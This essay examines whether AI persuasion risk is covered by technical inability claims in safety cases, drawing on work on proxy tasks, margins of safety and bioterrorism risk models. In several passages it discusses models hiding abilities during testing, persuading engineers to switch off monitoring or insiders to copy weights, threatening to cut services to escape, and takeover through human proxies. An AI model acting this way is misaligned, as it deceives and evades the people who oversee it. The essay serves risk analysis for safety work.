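# Does AI harm through persuaded humans depend on capabilities that other inability claims already cover?

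## What is an inability claim, and where does persuasion enter it?

In AI safety, an inability claim says that a model could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried. Developers rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model. These are usually technical inability claims, which concern a field such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, find that it cannot, and conclude that releasing the model will not lead to a biological attack.

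A model might also do harm by getting people to act, whether by argument, deception, inducement or threat. This is the persuasion route. The reduction argument is that this route adds no risk beyond what technical inability claims already cover, because a persuaded person still needs the skill, materials and access to do the damage. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how developers support an inability claim.

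### How developers argue for inability

An inability claim normally forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a stated setting. Six industries in the UK already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer names unacceptable outcomes, such as an event that kills thousands of people or does billions of dollars of damage. It then has to show that the chance of the AI systems causing one during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1%.

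There is more than one way to show this, and Clymer and colleagues explain the options with a robber and a diamond. Why won't the robber steal the diamond? An inability argument is that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even in an unguarded room. A control argument is that the robber might manage the theft if free, but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber is free and capable, and does not steal. (They add deference, where the head of the security service vouches for the diamond, with future AI advisors in mind.)

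Inability is the hardest of these to satisfy, because it has to hold even if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and lifted every restriction on its use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups a model's trained refusal to give dangerous instructions with real incapacity. Clymer and colleagues instead treat refusal as a matter of trustworthiness, since a model that declines to explain something may still be able to. Their stricter usage is better here because users can sometimes get around a refusal, but not a real lack of ability.

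The argument itself starts with a red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker. The red team lists the strategies by which users, or the AI systems themselves, could bring about an unacceptable outcome. Testing those strategies directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks. A proxy task is a safe test chosen so that a model that fails it could not do the dangerous thing either. Clymer and colleagues give three examples:

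| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon | A terrorist asks a chatbot for a detailed recipe | Score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development |
| AI systems acquire destructive power on their own | They earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they hold large financial resources | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using a web browser |
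| AI systems steal the weights of a more powerful AI system with harmful goals | They break into the laboratory's servers over the network | Find weaknesses in a login system, given a list of relevant information |

Next, the developer has to show that the model fails these tasks at its best. A poor score proves little, since careful prompting can raise a model's performance and a more advanced model might underperform on purpose. The red team therefore does the proxy task itself, records the work, and trains the model further on those demonstrations, which is called fine-tuning. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But the training may have gone wrong, or the demonstrations may have been too few or too similar. The model may also be able to do the task by a method that nobody demonstrated, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. An inability claim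 assumes that none of this happened, and Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand these assumptions well.

The developer also needs a margin of safety, meaning that the model should be far from having the dangerous ability, because a model that fails a test may succeed later. Users keep finding better prompts and better scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model to extend what it can do), and some models learn after release. Developers can measure this margin with easier versions of the task. If a model can manage only a simple exercise on the way to a full cyber attack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and the attack.

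### What the list of strategies leaves out

None of the three examples concerns harm through persuaded people. In each one, the AI systems either do the damage themselves or give a recipe to someone who already wants to do it. Clymer and colleagues present the table as illustrative, so this gap doesn't refute their method. They say an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, and a model that persuades someone to cause a catastrophe could meet that definition.

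Clymer and colleagues also give other examples of AI systems using people in the same work. They say that an AI system without legs must hire a human to run errands in person. They also describe AI systems that run hospitals or electric grids and privately threaten to shut down those services unless the developers help the systems escape. They do not provide a proxy task for either example.

The theft of model weights shows why the gap could matter. The strategy in the table is to break in over the network, and the proxy task tests the skills needed for that. But a model could also get the files by persuading an insider, an employee with legitimate access to the servers, to copy them. Failure on the login task is no evidence about whether the model could do this. The infant in the analogy cannot talk, but a robber who talks well might persuade a guard to bring the diamond out even if he could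 not walk.

An inability argument generalizes from a list of strategies to every possible strategy. This is sound only if each strategy off the list needs some ability that the proxy tasks have shown the model lacks. Some persuasion strategies may well meet this condition. A biology test probably covers a persuaded amateur who would need the model to explain how to grow a pathogen, but no test in the table obviously covers a persuaded employee with a server password. So leaving persuasion off the list may be harmless or a serious omission, depending on what the persuaded people still need from the model.

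Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, so they ask that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding them. This means working out who those attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Most of their discussion of missed strategies concerns scaffolding. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism they take up, observed that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on possible failures. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing the two side by side, with independent experts writing the risk case.

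At least one developer now treats the completeness of its threat modeling as a claim to argue for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim in its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### Who does the persuading

AI could cause harm through persuasion in two ways, which call for different evidence. In one, a misaligned model persuades people to help it pursue its own harmful goals. It might talk an engineer into switching off a monitoring system, or pay a stranger to collect a package, and these people may not know what they are contributing to. A developer claiming that a model lacks this ability has to consider that it might hide its persuasive skill during testing, just as it might hide its skill at hacking.

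In the other form, a human user uses a persuasive model on other people. The user already wants to cause harm and may have some of the means, but lacks accomplices or the access that a deceived employee could give. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much more likely the user is to succeed with the model than without it. Perfect alignment would not remove this danger, because a request for a moving letter or a friendly conversation often looks innocent. An inability claim, if it holds, covers both forms because it is about what happens when the model or its user tries to cause harm.

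Clymer and colleagues also allow for catastrophes that combine misuse with autonomous action, such as AI systems collaborating on their own initiative with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Which models can still be called technically unable

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that growing capability would eventually rule them out. Clymer and colleagues likewise thought that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in their table. As of late 2026, the strongest models are too capable for inability arguments to hold for cyber attacks or for known biological and chemical weapons.

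OpenAI cannot make an inability claim about cyber attack for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the model's release, rates Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Astra is the first OpenAI model to do so; OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol High, which is below Critical. The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on monitoring, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and the model's alignment, which are matters of control and trustworthiness.

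In biology and chemistry, a claim of inability can still be made, but only for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capability could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capability could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and holds the second judgment "with some uncertainty". The card also reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released.

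The margin of safety there looks thin. Anthropic said it was "much less clear" that the earlier Mythos 5 was below CB-2 than it had been for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judges Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes mixed results from its testing. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains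 that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have changed it. This is a weakness in an inability claim, because readers cannot judge the margin of safety without a fixed threshold.

Anthropic makes a comparable claim about automated AI research in its September card, rating Mythos 5.1 well below its own researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision not to trigger the corresponding threshold for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

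Anthropic cannot point to a clear failure by Mythos 5.1 at manipulation. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

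Many users, however, cannot use everything a model is able to do. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone, and a Fable user who wants help with a pathogen may get none. Clymer and colleagues would call this control, because the model has the ability and Anthropic withholds it. The question about persuasion also applies to control arguments. They use the same procedure of listing strategies and testing proxy tasks, so a strategy missing from the list weakens them too.

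Weaker models are the clearest remaining case of technical inability. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might convincingly show that a model well above GPT-2 and well below Astra fails at biology and cyber attack, but those results would not measure how well the model persuades.

The split between technical skill and persuasion is clearest in models from which developers have removed hazardous knowledge. Developers can filter dangerous facts out of the training data or erase them afterwards, which is called unlearning, and then keep checking that the model has not relearned them. Clymer and colleagues see value in this because even a very capable system is unlikely to carry out certain attacks without certain facts. But they rate the argument from missing knowledge as only weak to moderate in strength, because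 many ways of evading control need no special facts. The one they name is that AI systems "might persuade developers or other humans to help them." Developers might be unable to erase the skills behind such persuasion without damaging the model's general reasoning.

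## What is the case that persuasion adds nothing of its own?

Persuasion changes what a person is willing to do. It doesn't teach them microbiology or give them a key to the laboratory. The reduction argument starts from this difference between motive, which is a person's willingness to carry out or assist an act, and means, which are the skill, knowledge, materials, money and access that the act requires. Suppose a developer has good evidence that its model can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. At its strongest, the argument then runs as follows:

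1. A person or group needs the means to cause a catastrophe, however willing they are.
2. Persuasion gives people a motive but no means.
3. The people whom a model persuades either have the means between them or lack them.
4. If they lack the means, the model has to supply what is missing.
5. Technical inability claims show that the model cannot do this.
6. If they have the means, they are few, employers and governments screen and watch them, and they could have acted without the model.
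7. Persuasion by this model therefore adds no risk.

An amateur persuaded to want a pandemic would still have to learn how to grow and spread a pathogen, and a model that can't explain how to do this can't help them. A virologist wouldn't need the explanation, but few virologists have the right skills, they work among colleagues who may notice something odd, and they could do harm before they used the model.

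The argument also covers a model that puts the angry amateur in touch with the virologist. A group has the means only if at least one member does, so this group includes someone to whom premise 6 applies. The argument's answer to any scenario about recruiting experts or insiders rests on the claim that people with the means are few, watched and already able to act.

The last part of that claim is the weakest. A virologist with no wish to kill anyone could have released a pathogen but would not have, and persuasion supplies the missing motive. A defender of the argument therefore has to make the stronger claim that anyone with the means whom a model could talk into mass murder would have been found by a human recruiter anyway, since terrorist groups and hostile intelligence services also look for such people. The LessWrong essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a general form of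 this argument from a friend of its author. The friend holds that the market for power is mostly efficient, and that people, unlike software, notice new tricks and push back. If so, ambitious humans have already used most of the easy ways to gain power by persuasion, and society has adapted to them. This is plausible for a model that persuades about as well as a good recruiter, but less plausible for one that can hold a million private conversations at once.

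The reduction argument is compatible with AI persuasion working very well. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper on generative AI in the 2024 elections, makes a different argument, that mass persuasion is difficult and campaigns struggle to reach their audiences. If correct, this would reduce the risk of harm through persuaded humans, whatever the model's technical skill.

### Three versions of the argument

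The conclusion that persuasion adds "nothing" can mean three different things, and each version needs different evidence.

| Version | Claim | Premise it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Persuasion adds zero risk | Everyone with the means would have done the same without the model | One realistic case in which a technically weak model moves someone with the means who would otherwise have done nothing |
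| Quantitative | Persuasion adds little risk | People with the means are so few and so well guarded that persuading them rarely leads to harm | A catastrophe for which many people have the means, or safeguards that persuaded people often get past |
| Correlational | Technical tests give warning of dangerous persuasion | Models do not become dangerous persuaders before they become technically dangerous | A model that is technically weak and still a dangerous persuader |

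The strict version is the easiest to refute because it allows no exceptions. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) challenge it almost directly in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They say that the capabilities needed for extreme harm can sometimes be "supplied by the user or outsourced to other humans", and give crowdworkers as an example. They also list persuasion and manipulation as a dangerous capability separate from cyber-offense and weapons acquisition. A defender can reply that an outsourced chemist already had the means and so falls under premise 6. But nobody screens or watches crowdworkers the way a laboratory screens its staff.

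A developer has little reason to defend the strict version, because a safety case only has to show that risk is below a threshold, and the quantitative version would be enough for that. Experience also gives the quantitative version some support. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

How much protection do the safeguards around capable people give? Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, put a version of this question to eight experts who had done research on loss of control of AI or on related areas such as cybersecurity. The experts read five scenarios in which a model persuades someone to weaken human control over AI:

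- a chief executive relaxes safety standards under pressure
- a research director gives a promising safety program lower priority
- an engineer accepts a code change that contains a vulnerability
- a lead security engineer helps to copy a model's weights out of the company
- a security analyst suppresses important alerts

All five people already have the authority or access they need. On average, the experts thought a scheming model would make the harmful decision roughly 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than a non-scheming model would, but their estimates varied widely. For the engineer, one expert put the increase below 5 points because AI monitors would catch the vulnerability anyway. Several put it above 30, and one of these expected engineers to trust coding assistants because the assistants are usually reliable. The experts similarly disagreed about how realistic the scenarios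 were. Those who gave low ratings tended to stress the barriers to such an attack, while those who gave high ratings seemed to assume that the model had already overcome them.

The survey shows that the answer depends heavily on the monitors and procedures around the person, although eight people's guesses can't establish the size of the risk and the scenarios don't specifically involve technically weak models. Testing the model will not reveal a company's monitors and procedures, so Premise 6 makes the inability argument rely partly on a control argument. Clymer and colleagues want an inability claim to hold even if the developer publishes the model's weights, but once the weights are public, the reduction argument would depend on how well every laboratory, utility and server operator in the world watches its own staff.

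The correlational version is a weaker claim. It holds that persuasion could be dangerous, but that technical tests will give warning in time because skill at persuasion grows along with other capabilities. The nearest published discussion is Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which considers whether powerful persuasion will arrive well before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would become possible at least a year before such AI. By this standard, a person who knows that the AI may be lying, and who talks to it for as long as they like, has about a 50% chance of coming away trusting it above other sources. The estimate was 30% for an AI companion that influences its user about as much as an opinionated partner would. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

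Persuasion may come early because developers can train it on short conversations with quick feedback, whereas planning over months is much harder to train. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with a model and report their opinions afterwards. But persuasion may also come late, because human ancestors had good reason to resist manipulation and there may be few easy tricks left to find. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, since evolution shaped the mind for persuading people and not for mathematics. That order would fit the correlational version, although neither Barnes nor the commenter compares persuasion with tests in biology or cyber attack.

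Even a strong correlation across ordinary models could break down when a developer deliberately changes one of them, for example by removing its hazardous knowledge. The same could happen if a company trained a modest model specifically for sales or companionship. And a model such as GPT-6 Astra has already reached a concerning level of capability in cybersecurity, so the correlational version of the argument gives no reason to think it is unpersuasive.

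### Who comes near the argument

No published work appears to set out the reduction argument in full. Several writers accept parts of it or reach a similar conclusion for other reasons.

The most obvious occasion for making the reduction argument came in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before releasing a model and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, approved in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025): "Persuasion is gone; this seems right to me." He adds there that he is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, and less so about changes in people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on. He doesn't explain why, and he doesn't mention the means of causing harm. His distinction may count against the reduction argument, since a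 model that deceives an employee into handing over a password has manipulated someone without changing their views on anything important.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a *Fortune* report by Goldman and Kahn (2025), quotes critics of the decision and also describes the views of an AI safety researcher who defended it anonymously. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous" than the risk of helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. These are reasons to manage persuasion differently, but they don't imply that technical tests cover it. If anything, an inability claim is hard to support when developers cannot test the risk.

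The closest thing to a theory behind the argument is the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw between capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing without limit, but think society can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their preferred defenses are "downstream" of the model. Against phishing, they recommend email filters, browser protections and staff training, and against biological weapons, they want checks when people order materials. A persuaded person would face the same barriers as anyone else, which is close to premise 6.

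But a developer using the reduction argument would have trouble relying on Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can judge a model's danger without knowing how people will use it. In their phishing example, the attacker asks a model to search social media profiles and write a personalized email. None of the individual tasks is malicious, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. A model could therefore do its part without any skill that an advanced hacking test would measure.

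Narayanan and Kapoor had another reason to worry less about persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those already falsified or soon to be. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which AI outperformed 19 very experienced professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points and kept an advantage when the measure was real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donations as a test, because people often give to charity willingly. The experiment therefore removes much of the reason to expect humans to stay ahead, but it does not show that AI can talk people into something dangerous.

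The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar objection earlier, in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison.

Barnes comes closest to putting a number on the quantitative version of this case, suggesting that persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment is perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment failures. But that estimate mostly concerns AI that spreads ideologies and damages collective judgment, not AI that talks people into attacks. Barnes also suggests that about a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion.

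### The opposing thesis

Bostrom treats skill with people as a source of power in its own right. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

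Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs would be dangerous even with only roughly human abilities. They could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property with money they made by following the AIs' instructions. Because these "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond.

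This challenges the claim that useful people are few and watched, since almost anyone with enough money can rent a server. But Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AI copies, each able to do roughly any intellectual work a human can do remotely. Once they have a headquarters, they develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world. A developer could not make technical inability claims about such AIs, so a defender of the reduction argument can accept Karnofsky's whole scenario. It shows how much human allies would help a capable AI, but not what they would do for an incapable one.

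*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, even a capable rogue AI would have to rely on people to act in the physical world. Both sides can use this argument, because it makes persuasion central to any takeover but also means that the AI's plans depend on what its human helpers can do and get away with.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies less on technical skill. The essay suggests that an AI could back a "portfolio" of human proxies, drop those who make no progress and help a successful one take over a country. Dictators have ordered their subjects to build infrastructure and weapons that the dictators could not have built themselves, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. One commenter asks what an AI would do with this power if it persuaded brilliantly but could not solve robotics or run a civilization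 without humans. Another answers that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run things without people, and then take over. In that scenario, human engineers openly supply all of the missing technical skill because they believe the work is good.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical model that can reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation. It calls any interaction with such a model "dangerous by default". If that is right, premise 6 would fail completely, because the people who screen and watch others would be as easy to persuade as everyone else.

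### Ways the argument could fail

The reduction argument could turn out to be wrong at several points:

- Many people may have the means for mass harm and hold back only because they do not want to cause it.
- A persuaded leader with money or authority may be able to hire experts who never learn the purpose of their work, so that screening for bad intentions misses them.
- Some large harms may need no special means, only ordinary actions by a great many people.
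- A model may contribute planning and coordination, which tests of biology or hacking do not necessarily measure.
- A deceived insider may open a system that the model could not have broken into, and cyber evaluations may not test for this.
- Technical tests may assume that the attacker's people, money and access stay the same, when persuasion could increase all of them.
- Persuasive skill may develop ahead of technical skill, or remain after a developer has removed a model's hazardous knowledge.

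## Is mass harm rare for want of means or for want of motive?

Very few people have ever set out to kill thousands of strangers. If this is because hardly anyone is able to do it, a model that only persuades adds little risk. If it is because hardly anyone wants to, a persuasive model could be dangerous even with no skill in biology or hacking. A simple formula separates the two possibilities:

**Expected attacks per year = the sum, over all groups, of (number of people) × (share with the motive) × (chance of success given their means)**

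A group here is a set of people with similar means, such as virologists, or people with no scientific training. Technical uplift raises a group's chance of success, and persuasion raises the share of its members who have the motive. A technical inability claim is evidence that the model can't raise anyone's chance of success by much, but it puts no limit on how far the model could raise the share of people with the motive. It also doesn't show that everyone's chance of success is low to begin with, since a virologist's skill doesn't depend on how well the model does on a biology test.

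Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Untrained people | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Share with the motive | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Suppose one model makes untrained people ten times more likely to succeed, which raises their expected attacks from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. A second model gives no technical help but makes the motive ten times more common among skilled people, which raises their expected attacks from 0.003 to 0.03 a year. The second model adds 0.027 expected attacks a year, three times the 0.009 added by the first, but a developer who tested only for technical uplift would stop the first model and release the second.

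However, this ranking depends on the figures. If skilled people succeed only 1 time in 100, their expected number of attacks starts at 0.0003 and the tenfold rise in motive adds just 0.0027, so the technical uplift is the greater danger. The two increases are equal when skilled people succeed about 1 time in 30.

Motive also has more room to grow than means. A skilled person who already succeeds 1 time in 10 can become at most ten times more likely to succeed, but a motive that one person in a million has could in principle become thousands of times more common. This comparison doesn't establish whether persuasion could cause anything like that increase.

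### Long chains and strong actors

Which group matters most also depends on how many steps an attacker has to get right. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps from intent to biological event, all of which the actor has to pass. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is tiny for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest. Power in the model follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

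The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step, so each added step cuts a weak actor's chance by a larger proportion than a strong actor's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak actor passes each step 50% of the time, a strong actor passes 90% of the time, and there are ten weak actors for every strong one. Over six steps, a weak actor succeeds 1.6% of the time and a strong one 53%, so a successful attack is more likely to come from a strong actor even though there are fewer of them. Over two steps, the chances are 25% and 81%, and most successful attacks come from weak actors.

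Sandberg and Nelson found that this pattern holds more generally. If an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps an attack requires falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits who succeeds more than any other.

This result is a problem for the reduction argument. A model with no technical ability makes the chain of steps to mass harm no shorter or easier, so the likely perpetrator is still someone powerful, and most powerful people have no wish to start. The better a technical inability claim holds, the more of the remaining risk depends on whether capable people want to cause harm.

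Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that one step is so much harder than the rest that it settles the question. He thinks that only a well-funded program intent on harm could produce a biological agent with global consequences, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes the hard step easier. He also says Sandberg and Nelson find most of the danger among the many weak actors, but they reach that conclusion only for short chains of steps.

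If Montague is right, a model that talked a lone virologist into mass murder would not cause a global catastrophe. Persuasion would matter at that scale only if it influenced governments or other large organizations. But his argument is about the worst outcomes, and a safety case can also treat a few thousand deaths as unacceptable.

### Putting real estimates into the formula

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated each factor for one kind of attack, in which up to five people acting on their own try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He calls the share of people who would try in a given year the "radicalization rate", and counts only those who would put in at least a month of serious effort. These are his central estimates without AI help, with a last column that multiplies the two before it:

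| Group | People | Number who could do it | Would try, per million per year | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
| Graduates in science and technical subjects | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Others | 200 million | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The biologists are about an eighth of the people who could carry out an attack, but they account for roughly two-thirds of the expected attacks because Righetti assumes they radicalize at a higher rate. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought biologists are more aware of the option, and people are more likely to attempt something if they expect it to work.

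Righetti then supposes that AI can teach laboratory skills and help plan the operation. The chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year. He doesn't estimate the effect of persuasion, but by his figures, a tenfold rise in motive among the biologists alone would add about 0.06 attacks a year. He gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the extra attacks would add about 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, slightly more than the technical help does.

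A tenfold rise sounds enormous, but among 150,000 biologists it would take only one more willing person every two and a half years.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Righetti puts the chance of an attack in a given year, without AI help, at between 0.1% and 8%. He also expects the radicalization rate, which is the factor that persuasion acts on, to be harder to narrow through further research than the other factors.

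His report also gives a reason to doubt that motive and means are separate, since persistence seems to be partly both. He surveyed biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters on how often a science graduate would succeed at the laboratory work after different amounts of effort. Their median estimates were 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve. If those estimates are right, a model that kept a graduate working for twelve months instead of three could raise the chance of success almost ninefold without explaining any biology.

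Means can also affect motive. In his scenario with AI help, Righetti doubles the radicalization rate for everyone except the biologists, so technical uplift there makes people more willing as well as more able.

### Which factor is scarce?

The historical record is a poor guide here because it shows only the combined effect of means and motive. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included, while Montague estimated 40 to 70.

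Suppose one in 10,000 capable people wanted to start an epidemic in any given year. Over 40 years, a population of 10,000 capable people would include about 40 would-be attackers, and it would be surprising if none had succeeded. A population of 50 would probably include none. The absence of such attacks is therefore good evidence that motive is rare if Sharkey's larger count is right, but almost no evidence if Montague's smaller count is right.

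Other evidence suggests that means are scarce. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database of 593 events since 1990 in which violent groups or individuals outside government pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These people generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological efforts were extremely rare, and all were crimes involving insiders. Of 32 abandoned plots, at least 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons, so those plotters still wanted to attack.

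*How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. Its author believes that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, but admits that his breakdown of the risk relies on "vibes and heuristics".

The argument that motive is scarce starts from the observation that political violence is common but rarely aims at mass death. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) draws on a catalog of nearly 157,000 terrorist attacks since 1970 and finds that those with mass casualties are exceedingly rare. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) finds that few violent organizations pursue unconventional weapons.

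Difficulty may explain some of this, but Olvera's interviewees said another reason is that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious disease or control its timing, and a bomb or a gun works better for almost any goal. Righetti adds that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person. A persuader would therefore have to make someone want, or at least accept, indiscriminate death, which takes more than making them violent.

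Righetti also lists reasons to think the motive is more common than it looks. Some doomsday and anti-human ideologies approve of mass death, and a person acting alone has fewer allies whom an attack might harm. Public records miss people who gave up or whom the police stopped quietly. For one toxin, public reports imply about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

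Binder's data also suggest that ordinary access can matter as much as expertise for smaller attacks. Twelve individuals each killed at least five people with chemical, biological or similar agents, for a total of 203 deaths, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives. In another case, a criminal group in Hawaii that released a pesticide in nightclubs had access to a fumigation company's chemicals. None of these attacks came near the scale of a catastrophe.

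### People who already had the means

Motive is easiest to measure among people who already have the means. An airline pilot doesn't need a model's help to crash a plane. Righetti counts six murder-suicide attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024. With about 333,000 pilots in the world, that is roughly one attempt per three million pilot-years. Passengers are protected from this kind of attack mostly because so few pilots want to carry one out.

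On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 flew it into the French Alps. CBS News' *Report on crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 released* says that the crash killed 150 people, including him, and that he had consulted dozens of doctors in the weeks before. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that two weeks before the crash a physician had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither this physician, nor the psychiatrist who prescribed his medication, nor anyone else told the authorities, so his employer had no grounds to stop him from flying.

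Premise 6 of the reduction argument depends on employers and governments watching the people who have the means to cause mass harm. Pilots are among the most closely examined workers, and this monitoring still failed because the people who knew about the danger did not report it.

The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army laboratory, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters of 2001 (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. Ivins died in 2008 as investigators were closing in on him (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*), so no court tested the case against him. Righetti mentions that Ivins was suspected of wanting to win political support for his own research on anthrax vaccines. If so, he acted out of worry about his career rather than a wish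 to cause mass death.

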